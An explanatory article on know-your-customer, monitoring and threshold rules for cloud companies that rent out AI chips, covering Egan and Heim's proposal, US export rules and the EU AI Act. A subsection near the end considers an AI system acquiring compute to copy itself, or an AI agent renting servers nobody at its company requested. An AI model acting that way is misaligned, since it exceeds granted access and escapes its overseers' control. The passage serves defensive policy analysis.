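# Know-your-customer and monitoring rules for cloud AI computing

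## Why rules are aimed at the companies that rent out AI chips

Know-your-customer and monitoring rules for cloud AI computing are duties that governments place, or have proposed to place, on companies that rent out the chips for building and running AI models. At a minimum, these companies must identify their customers. Fuller versions also require them to track how much computing each customer uses, report the largest uses to the government and refuse service to some customers. The term know-your-customer (KYC) comes from banking, where institutions verify their clients' identities and watch transactions for signs of money laundering.

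The firms that build the most capable AI models need tens of thousands of expensive chips at once, and some of the largest firms rent nearly all of theirs. Few companies rent out chips on that scale, so a rule for these suppliers can reach many developers. Such a rule doesn't cover companies that own their chips, and it can miss a dangerous model that is small enough to train on an order no supplier would notice.

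### What a customer rents

A cloud company that sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rents out hardware in its data centre, which customers control over a network and use to run their own software. The most important hardware for AI work is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Each computer holds several chips, and a fast network links many computers into a cluster. Sending questions to a finished model over the internet is a different service, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a detailed study of what these companies could do for regulators, excludes from its definition of a compute provider ("compute" means computing power).

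A small customer can open an account online, enter a payment card and start work. A customer who wants ten thousand chips in one place negotiates a contract, and the provider reserves the hardware or builds it, sometimes for that customer alone. Microsoft built a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI's sole use, according to Microsoft's white paper *Governing AI* (2023). In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to the developer xAI, and part of a second site. The price is up to $15 billion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

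Developers rent chips mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. For a large model, this can occupy a whole cluster for months. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. It also takes a great many chips, but it does not need the same specialised cluster, and a company can spread it over data centres in several countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A very large bill is therefore weak evidence that a customer is building one very large model.

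Every rule in this field needs a unit. A FLOP is a single calculation, typically a multiplication or an addition of two numbers, and a count of FLOP says how much computing a job took in total. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of calculations that hardware can do each second. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Real jobs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and utilisation is the share of the peak that a job in fact achieves. Cloud bills use the chip-hour, one chip rented for one hour. The quantities fit together like this:

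total FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Running 10,000 H100s for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours and, at 40% utilisation, performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider's billing records show the chip-hours and the type of chip, but not the utilisation. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal partly on the fact that providers already have these records.

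### Rented chips and owned chips

The five developers with the most AI computing power at the end of 2025 were probably all American. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the combined peak speed of each developer's mix of chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Nearly all rented |
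| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly its parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | Mostly its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48% of that total, but the estimates are too uncertain to support anything more precise than "roughly half". Google DeepMind's figure, for example, could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million.

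It is easier to estimate who owns the world's AI chips than how many are rented out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Oracle mainly rents its chips out, while Meta has no cloud division. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, but that half includes computing for Google's own models, which it sells to companies as a service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists renting to outside customers, supplying in-house AI labs and powering the companies' own products as the three main uses of these chips, and calls their relative size "quite unclear". Any single percentage for the rented share of the world's AI computing would therefore be a guess.

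Firms also switch between renting chips, owning them and supplying them to others. In late 2025, Meta signed large contracts to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. A few months later, xAI, which had been the only major independent developer to own most of its chips, was supplying Anthropic. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

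Heim and colleagues would treat a company that supplies its own computing as a provider, so that developers can't avoid the rules by calling their use internal. This closes the gap on paper, but it loses much of the benefit of going through a provider, because the provider is no longer separate from the developer.

Small models are harder to cover with these rules. Microsoft conceded in 2023 that the amount of computing used in training is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and is unlikely to remain a useful one as algorithms become more efficient. The usual worry is biology, and the US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, set separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cloud provider could not have checked compliance from its ordinary records, which show how heavily the chips are used but not what data they process.

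### The case for the provider as the point of control

Microsoft, itself a cloud provider, made one of the early calls for these rules. In a white paper published in May 2023, it asked governments to license the most capable models and also the data centres that train and run them, which it described as "an effective control point". It also proposed extending KYC, a concept from banking. Developers would have to know their cloud by using only licensed data centres. For sensitive uses, cloud operators would have to know the customers who access a model, and they might report any use of computing that looked like a large training run. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) quoted the full slogan, which was to know "one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content". In July, Microsoft (2023) included support for licensing and for an expanded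 KYC concept in its voluntary commitments on AI.

Microsoft was not neutral. It was OpenAI's supplier, and a licence that a company of its size could get fairly easily might have kept smaller rivals out. But the licence would also have applied to Microsoft's own data centres, and independent researchers soon reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning.

The case for regulating these companies starts with the fact that computing is physical. A large cluster is hard to hide, its owner can control who uses it, and anyone with access to its meters can measure how much computing it does, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace. Supply is also concentrated. Between 2024 and 2026, Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia disclosures that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. A regulator would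 therefore deal with far fewer firms than a banking supervisor does. Each provider serves several developers and can identify its few very large users, so the regulator need not contact the many small ones.

Providers' records would also let officials check a developer's account of a training run. Rules for AI developers rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues expect the temptation to slant those reports to grow.

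Egan and Heim rely most on a comparison with export controls. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government cannot recall it or control how it is used, and a buyer can combine chips from many small purchases into a large cluster. A customer who rents the same chip remotely has only the computing power it is using at that moment, and the provider knows how much that is and can cut it off. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a July 2023 bill that would have banned remote access from China outright. They expected a ban to make American cloud companies lose customers and to push China towards its own chips or other suppliers, whereas without a ban, providers could monitor small users and cut off large ones.

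Cloud providers can cut off a customer's access, which gives them a real advantage over sellers of shipped chips, but this works only if someone recognises the customer or the job before training ends. After that, the customer can copy the weights and leave, and Microsoft itself called moving weights across borders "trivial". Closing the account the next day does not recover the weights.

### Four roles for a provider

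Heim and colleagues describe four roles a provider could play. A securer protects the models and data on its machines, for example with access controls that keep a thief from copying a developer's weights. A record keeper stores basic facts about who used how much computing, so that after an accident investigators can trace the company that trained the system. A verifier checks what customers say. If a developer claims to be training several small models, none of which it would have to report, the provider compares that claim with the pattern of use on its machines. An enforcer restricts service, for instance by withholding the chips for a very large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government.

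Reporting is separate from all four in their scheme. A provider might keep records for years and hand them over only under a warrant, or a law might require a report on every large training run. Airlines already have comparable duties to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

Providers are readier for some of these roles than for others. They already keep detailed records and close accounts, and Heim and colleagues rated both as highly feasible in 2024. The researchers thought providers could probably recognise large training and inference jobs from ordinary technical data. They judged existing security good enough against opportunists but not against patient, well-funded experts. They said providers would have to read the customer's code or data to check what data went into a model, or to block one model while leaving the rest of the account alone. Enforcement is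 also commercially difficult because the customer to be cut off may be paying the provider billions of dollars a year.

### Different aims, different schemes

Supporters of regulating providers have quite different goals. Microsoft and the researchers above want governments to know who is building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and to check that the builders take precautions.

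Export-control officials care about where the customer comes from. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

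The oldest aim of these rules is to stop criminals and hostile states from launching cyberattacks from rented machines. This aim motivated the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on foreign cloud customers that never became final.

| Aim | Customers covered | Threshold | What follows a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of frontier models | Any developer, domestic or foreign | Very high, in total FLOP | Officials question the developer about testing and safeguards; in stricter versions the provider withholds chips until the developer has approval |
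| Export control | Companies based in restricted countries, or with parents there, wherever the data centre is | The combined power of the chips within the customer's reach | The supplier needs a licence, or must stop the service |
| Stopping cybercrime | All foreign customers, however small | None for identity checks | Investigators trace the account; the government may restrict a customer or a whole country |

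A scheme designed for one of these aims serves the others badly. An overseer of frontier models wants to know about OpenAI, but both of the other schemes exclude it because it is an American company. A cybercrime investigator wants to know about a thief who rents one server under a false name, but the thief uses far too little computing to cross any threshold for large models. A Chinese company that runs a harmless chatbot on a big block of rented chips in Malaysia is a concern only for export control.

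The 2024 proposal's legal basis was cybercrime, but it also called for reports on AI training. According to FedScoop, a news site on government technology, these reports would cover any foreign customer training a large model that could help in cyberattacks, and would include the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address. The government could then impose "special measures", which *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as prohibitions or conditions on particular customers or countries. The proposal did not cover American developers, although most of the leading developers are American. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend record keeping to domestic customers above a frontier threshold.

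### Main dates

- **January 2021:** a US executive order directs the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.
- **May 2023:** Microsoft calls for KYC and licensed AI data centres.
- **October 2023:** Egan and Heim publish the first detailed KYC proposal for compute providers.
- **January 2024:** the Commerce Department proposes its rule on foreign cloud customers.
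- **January 2026:** the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes KYC procedures against unauthorised remote access a condition of some chip exports.
- **November 2026:** a licence requirement for data centres that give Chinese and certain other companies large-scale remote access takes effect, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

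## Verifying who the customer is

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that a cloud company should have to find out who is behind a very large order before giving the customer access to the chips. Banks have run most of the necessary checks for decades. The checks are difficult when a customer hides its owners behind other companies. This has become harder to detect since 2023, because the US government has given up most of the ownership register that the proposal relied on.

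### How banks check their customers

American banks check their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Patriot Act of 2001 strengthened. A bank first collects and confirms a new customer's basic details through a customer identification programme. It also rates the customer's risk. Riskier customers get enhanced due diligence, which means they must answer more questions and provide more proof, for instance about where their money comes from. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify and verify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then monitors the account and, if something looks wrong, sends a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules.

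Banks must still follow the current duty to identify beneficial owners, which FinCEN set out in 2016. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make permanent an existing exemption that spares banks from collecting the owners' details again each time the same company opens another account. *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, welcomes the change, arguing that repeatedly asking the same customer the same questions has little value. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, is writing the EU's detailed rules. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) specifies what firms must collect for simplified, standard and enhanced due diligence, and which sources are reliable enough to verify an identity.

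The American rules had a discouraging start. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply, and customers got better at avoiding being reported.

The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including money for 350 staff.

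These figures are a poor guide to what a cloud scheme would cost. They cover all work against financial crime, and banks have to check everyone who opens an account, whereas Egan and Heim expected a handful of models to exceed their threshold in 2023. They thought the burden would be low because it would fall on companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can afford compliance departments. But the burden would stay low only if the threshold stayed high. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on every foreign customer, which would be much closer to what banks do.

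Banks also have international support that cloud companies lack. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards and lists the countries that fail to meet them. The Egmont Group links 166 national financial intelligence units so that they can share what they learn. Egan and Heim wanted something similar for computing in the long run, but acknowledged that nobody was yet responsible for policing access to the cloud.

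### The check, step by step

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, calls Egan and Heim's proposal the most detailed in its field. The full check would apply only to customers near a threshold of total computing, initially set at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers would track each customer's total chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the check. Egan and Heim expected few customers to take providers by surprise, because orders this large normally go through a sales team.

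The provider first asks for the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, along with the founding documents that set out how the company is run. It also asks for lists of directors, senior managers and board members.

The provider then collects these details for key staff and every beneficial owner: full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. Egan and Heim took their definition of a beneficial owner from FinCEN: an individual who, directly or indirectly, either exercises substantial control over the company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, a 2024 proposal that was never finished, used the same test.

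The 25% ownership threshold is easy to apply, but companies can easily stay under it. If four founders each own a quarter of a company, all four are beneficial owners, but if five founders each own 20%, none of them qualifies through ownership. The provider then has to judge who exercises "substantial control". The same problem can arise with a subsidiary of a large listed company, where the parent is well known but each of its thousands of shareholders owns only a small stake.

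The provider then verifies the customer's information, partly by checking domestic and foreign government registers. It also asks in general terms what the computing is for and, if the customer plans to rent the chips to others, who those others are. Egan and Heim concede that a provider will struggle to confirm a customer's stated purpose, because cloud companies promise their customers privacy and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. But the provider can compare the stated purpose with the order. A request for thousands of closely networked chips is more consistent with a large training run than with a small company's chatbot.

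After that the provider compares the names with government lists. One is the Treasury's list of people and organisations under sanctions, and another is the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department puts foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. A match would make the customer "high-risk", and the provider would report it to the government. The authors suggest several other grounds for a report:

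- The company, its owners or its board have strong ties to a country of concern.
- A director or senior manager is currently affiliated with a research institution there.
- The customer logs in from that country, or moves large amounts of data to or from it.
- Nobody can tell where the company's money comes from.
- The company comes from a country on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list, which in August 2023 meant North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.
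- The customer wants far more computing than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

Some of these would flag many innocent customers. Many AI researchers have a link to a Chinese university, and a leading developer requests record amounts of computing for each new generation of models. Flagging those large requests is useful in a scheme meant to inform the government about frontier AI, but it doesn't indicate whether the customer is honest.

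Reporting a customer need not lead to refusing them service. Two months later, Heim and Egan's comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), recommended refusing above-threshold computing only to organisations on the Entity List, not to whole countries. They reasoned that the government could widen the restrictions quickly if models turned out to be dangerous.

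Checks continue after the customer gets access. The provider watches for new contracts that take the customer over the threshold, purchases too large for the stated project, and usage that does not fit it. It keeps records of the large orders it accepts and rejects so that investigators can use them later. Other providers also benefit from knowing about a refusal, because a rejected customer is likely to try a competitor next. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information about attempts at evasion, though they worried that US antitrust law might prevent this. They mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. It would not catch a rejected customer who came back under the name of a new company.

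### A new company asks for 4,000 chips

Suppose a company formed in Delaware six weeks ago asks to rent 4,000 H100s for half a year. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, on the scale of GPT-4's training run. The company's only shareholder is a holding company in a country whose corporate register is closed to the public. A Chinese firm on the Entity List has lent the holding company the money for the rental and will send its own engineers to do the training. At first, the provider knows only what is on the application form.

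| Step | What the provider finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | A valid company with no history | Little; but honest AI start-ups are new too |
| Directors | Two real people with genuine passports | Whether they decide anything |
| Beneficial owners | One individual, named by the holding company as its sole owner | The Chinese lender, which owns no shares |
| Government registers | Confirmation that the Delaware company exists | Who owns the holding company |
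| Stated purpose | "Training a customer-service model", on a cluster that suits a large training run | Who will get the finished model |
| Sanctions and export lists | No match for any name on the form | A listed firm that nobody has named |
| High-risk profile | A large sum of money with no clear source | Chinese engineers who log in through another country |
| Monitoring | Heavy, steady use, as ordered | Nearly everything, if the customer sticks to its story |

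The list search is the quickest step, but it is nearly useless here because the applicant chose the names. The unexplained money is a much better lead. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider could require the company to explain its funding or lose access. The provider might well uncover the arrangement if it asks for the loan agreement and insists on talking to the engineers, but it will not if it accepts a letter from the company's lawyer.

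A list search can fail even when the Chinese firm buys the holding company outright, because the firm may buy through a subsidiary whose name is not on any list. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to address this in September 2025 by extending its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. An exporter who knew that a listed party owned part of a customer would have to work out the total share before going ahead, or else apply for a licence, according to JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*. But the bureau suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, the restrictions generally applied only to the listed party itself during the suspension, though exporters still had to look out for warning signs in an unlisted subsidiary.

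According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025), the bureau admitted when it introduced the rule that ownership can be hard to trace, and warned exporters about "opaque ownership structures" in some countries. It told them to treat a significant minority stake, or board members shared with a listed company, as a red flag.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access covers computing that a data centre provides "to or for" a company that is based in a restricted country or has its ultimate parent there. This works well for the subsidiary of a listed Chinese company, where the 25% test identifies no individual owner but the parent is obvious. It works less well for the 4,000-chip order, because the lender is not the applicant's parent and the provider would have to discover that the computing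 was really "for" the Chinese firm.

Heim and Egan point out that a provider can check a customer's identity again at any time, even if the first check failed. If investigators identify the Chinese firm in the third month, the provider can still close the account and prevent the remaining three months of training.

### The register that was cut back

Egan and Heim saw the danger of shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. They expected help from a new US register, under which the Corporate Transparency Act would require companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were, starting in January 2024.

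The register had barely started operating when FinCEN issued an interim rule in March 2025 that exempted every company formed in the United States, along with its owners, according to its *Fact Sheet*. The exemption became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and that they need to name only their foreign owners.

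Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* calculates that the 2025 rule exempted 99.945% of the companies that the law had covered, releasing about 36.5 million American companies and leaving at most 20,000 foreign ones.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners "without compromising our national security". The Treasury has also argued that the risk comes mainly from foreign actors, which would explain why it kept the duty for foreign companies. But foreigners can set up American companies, which weakens this argument. A Chinese investor who registers a foreign company in Delaware may have to report, but can avoid this by forming a new company there instead. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for ownership disclosure, says foreign adversaries and criminals commonly use American companies that are now exempt. It quotes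 Nelson Bunn of the National District Attorneys Association, who says the change has significantly hindered prosecutors investigating US shell companies.

The register may return, because 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the exemption and asked the court to stop the deletion in the meantime. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting records. New York has its own disclosure law for limited liability companies, but it took effect with a narrower scope than the state first intended, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

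A cloud provider could not have searched even the complete register. FinCEN's rule gave access to six groups, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Publishes Final Rule on Access to Beneficial Ownership Information* (2024): federal security and law enforcement agencies, state and local police with a court's authorisation, certain foreign authorities, banks with the customer's consent, the agencies that supervise those banks, and Treasury staff. Cloud providers would have needed a change in the rules, or an official to look up the owner for them. The main loss is therefore a second check by the government, in which an investigator who received a provider's report on the Delaware company could have compared the owner on the form with the owner in the register. A mismatch would have been strong evidence of deception.

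Without the register, a provider can still use state records to confirm that a company exists and when it was formed, though many of these records do not name the owners. It can also check passports and lists of sanctioned people. Egan and Heim argued that companies would have ownership details ready because their banks demand them. This is still true, and a provider can ask for the same papers. But those papers are only as reliable as the customer who supplies them, and the bank's copy may date from when the company opened its first account.

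The best remaining option is to investigate customers by hand. Egan and Heim suggested that a government team could carry out its own investigations and spot checks, since so few customers want this much computing. This is realistic for a few dozen companies and would have a fair chance of identifying the customer behind the 4,000-chip order, but it could not protect a scheme that covers every foreign account.

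How much the loss matters depends on the government's aim. If it wants to know who is building frontier models, it mostly deals with well-known companies that do not hide their owners. The loss does far more harm to export control, because the customers officials are looking for have a strong reason to set up shell companies.

### What providers have to check today

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US law did not require cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips. They suspected that sales teams already did something similar with large customers to make sure of being paid. They also thought providers probably had ways to spot one customer posing as several, since they need to stop people from evading their terms of service. Neither practice does much to reveal hidden owners, and a check on ability to pay would not flag a shell company that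 pays tens of millions of dollars in advance.

The 2024 proposal would have required many providers to collect more identification than they did at the time, according to the legal analysis *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). It would also have required providers to confirm beneficial owners. The government never completed the rule, so providers did not have to meet these requirements.

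Knowing a customer's identity achieves little if nobody has to act on it, as one well-known case shows. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, although export controls stopped Chinese organisations from buying such chips directly. The arrangement came to light only when Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The university was not a shell company, and a provider would have known from its name alone where it was based.

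Chip export rules have begun to impose firmer duties. The January 2026 rule on certain exports to China requires KYC procedures at the company that receives the chips (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The US government has imposed similar conditions in individual deals, including for some countries in the Middle East, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

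Scrutiny of customers is uneven, because it can depend on the export licence for a data centre's chips and on the terms a particular government negotiated. A customer who wants to avoid scrutiny can look for a data centre with lighter conditions.

### When the customer is an AI system

All these checks assume that the customer is a person or a company. In a footnote, Egan and Heim raised the possibility that an AI system might behave like a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and try to get more computing, for example to run copies of itself. They wanted providers to make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

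Asking for documents would stop an AI system that applied for thousands of chips in its own name, because it has no certificate of incorporation, date of birth or tax number. But a system does not need thousands of chips just to keep running. Eight H100s, which fit in one server, would perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, and the 90-day run on 10,000 chips described earlier uses about 300 times as much. A scheme with a threshold at the scale of GPT-4's training would not cover such a small customer.

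Egan and Heim suggested reaching small accounts with a light identity check for everyone who rents computing. The government could require this check under the 2021 executive order on foreign cloud customers and keep the full investigation for customers above the threshold. An AI system would need a person's identity to pass the light check. It could steal one, or hire or persuade someone to help, and any of these would at least give investigators a person to look for.

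Identity checks are weakest when an AI system already has access to a genuine account. A company might let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, rent servers when its work requires them. The 2024 proposal defined a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with the provider, so the customer here is the company. The company's identity documents would still be valid if the agent started renting servers that nobody at the company had asked for.

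A provider would be more likely to notice this from the size of the orders. It could set a spending limit for the agent and call a named person at the company when the agent tries to exceed it. Egan and Heim already propose that providers look for purchases that exceed what the stated project needs, but only among customers large enough to be training a frontier model.

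## Thresholds: which customers and workloads are covered

The full identity check that Egan and Heim propose applies only to customers who use a great deal of computing, as do most other duties in this field. Lawmakers have measured the amount as the total number of calculations that go into one model, as the speed of a cluster, and as the combined power of the chips that a data centre makes available to certain customers. The resulting thresholds are hard to compare directly, so they are converted here into Nvidia H100 chips. The US rule of November 2026 applies above about 760 chips, while one threshold in the US executive order of 2023 was about 100,000.

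### Total operations for one model

Under the 2023 order, developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and these two thresholds were to apply until the Secretary defined them, according to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023). President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. A 2026 order creates a new category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

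The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Article 51(2) of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest training runs would grow from the EU threshold to the American one in about 20 months.

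A developer can estimate its total before it starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one.

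A cloud provider knows neither of those numbers. Egan and Heim propose that it use the customer's chip-hours instead. A customer's total includes experiments, failed runs and any inference as well as a model's training run, so Heim and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what a single job could have used. A running total also needs a time limit, because a company that kept 3,800 H100s busy would pass 10^26 operations after about two and a half years, even if it had never trained a large model.

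### Speed of a cluster

The 2023 order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whatever they used it for. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, on machines in a single data centre connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. Heim and colleagues thought this would let the government know about the most significant sites, but noted that the threshold was too high to capture every cluster capable of training a frontier model.

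The order did not specify the precision of the numbers in these operations, and chips calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A cluster therefore needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but only about 51,000 at 8 bits. Newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which lowers the count further. A company with 70,000 H100s could have argued in good faith that it had nothing to report, while an official could have read the same text as requiring a report.

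The gap mattered most for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Providers were to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help in cyberattacks. Until the Secretary of Commerce chose a better test, a model met that description only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 38,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, but its speed is less than 40% of the second threshold at 16-bit precision and still below it at 8-bit. A foreign developer could therefore have trained a model well above the first threshold without meeting the second, by using a smaller cluster for three months instead of a larger one for one month.

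### Capacity supplied to a customer

American export officials avoid the precision problem by using total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits, the speed doubles and the length halves, so the TPP stays the same.

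Officials first used TPP to decide which chips need an export licence. The main category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that meet a further condition, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold.

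The November 2026 rule adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of many chips. The introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to "significant volumes" of computing for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other places. Morrison Foerster and a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), both give the figure as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. That equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each.

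This threshold does not depend, at least on its face, on how long the customer rents the chips. A customer who rents 800 H100s for one day is above it, while one who rents 700 for a year is below it despite getting more than 300 times as much computing. That is a strange result if the aim is to limit how large a model the customer can train. But the threshold is convenient for suppliers, who know how many chips a contract covers when they sign it and need not predict how long or how hard the customer will run them. An exporter also has to decide whether it needs a licence before the chips have been shipped or used.

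The count includes "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The 2023 order counted only machines in a single data centre, so an owner could have stayed below its threshold by splitting the machines between two.

It is less clear whether the 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers combined. Suppose three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre in Malaysia. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. The bureau's introduction refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". Morrison Foerster lists how the total is calculated among the main points for businesses to raise in public comments. Until the bureau clarifies this, a cautious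 operator would have to count the start-ups together.

### Converting between the thresholds

The formula for total FLOP, turned round, gives the number of chips that a job needs:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

For 10^26 operations, take an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, utilisation of 34% and 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7,776,000) ≈ 38,000 chips

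At the 40% utilisation used in the earlier examples, the answer would be about 32,500.

| Threshold | Figure | In H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, mainly biological data | 10^23 operations | 38 for 90 days | Rescinded |
| US rule of November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP | 760, for any period | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | 3,800 for 90 days | In force |
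| US order of 2023, any model | 10^26 operations | 38,000 for 90 days | Rescinded |
| US order of 2023, cluster | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 at 16 bits, 51,000 at 8 bits | Rescinded |

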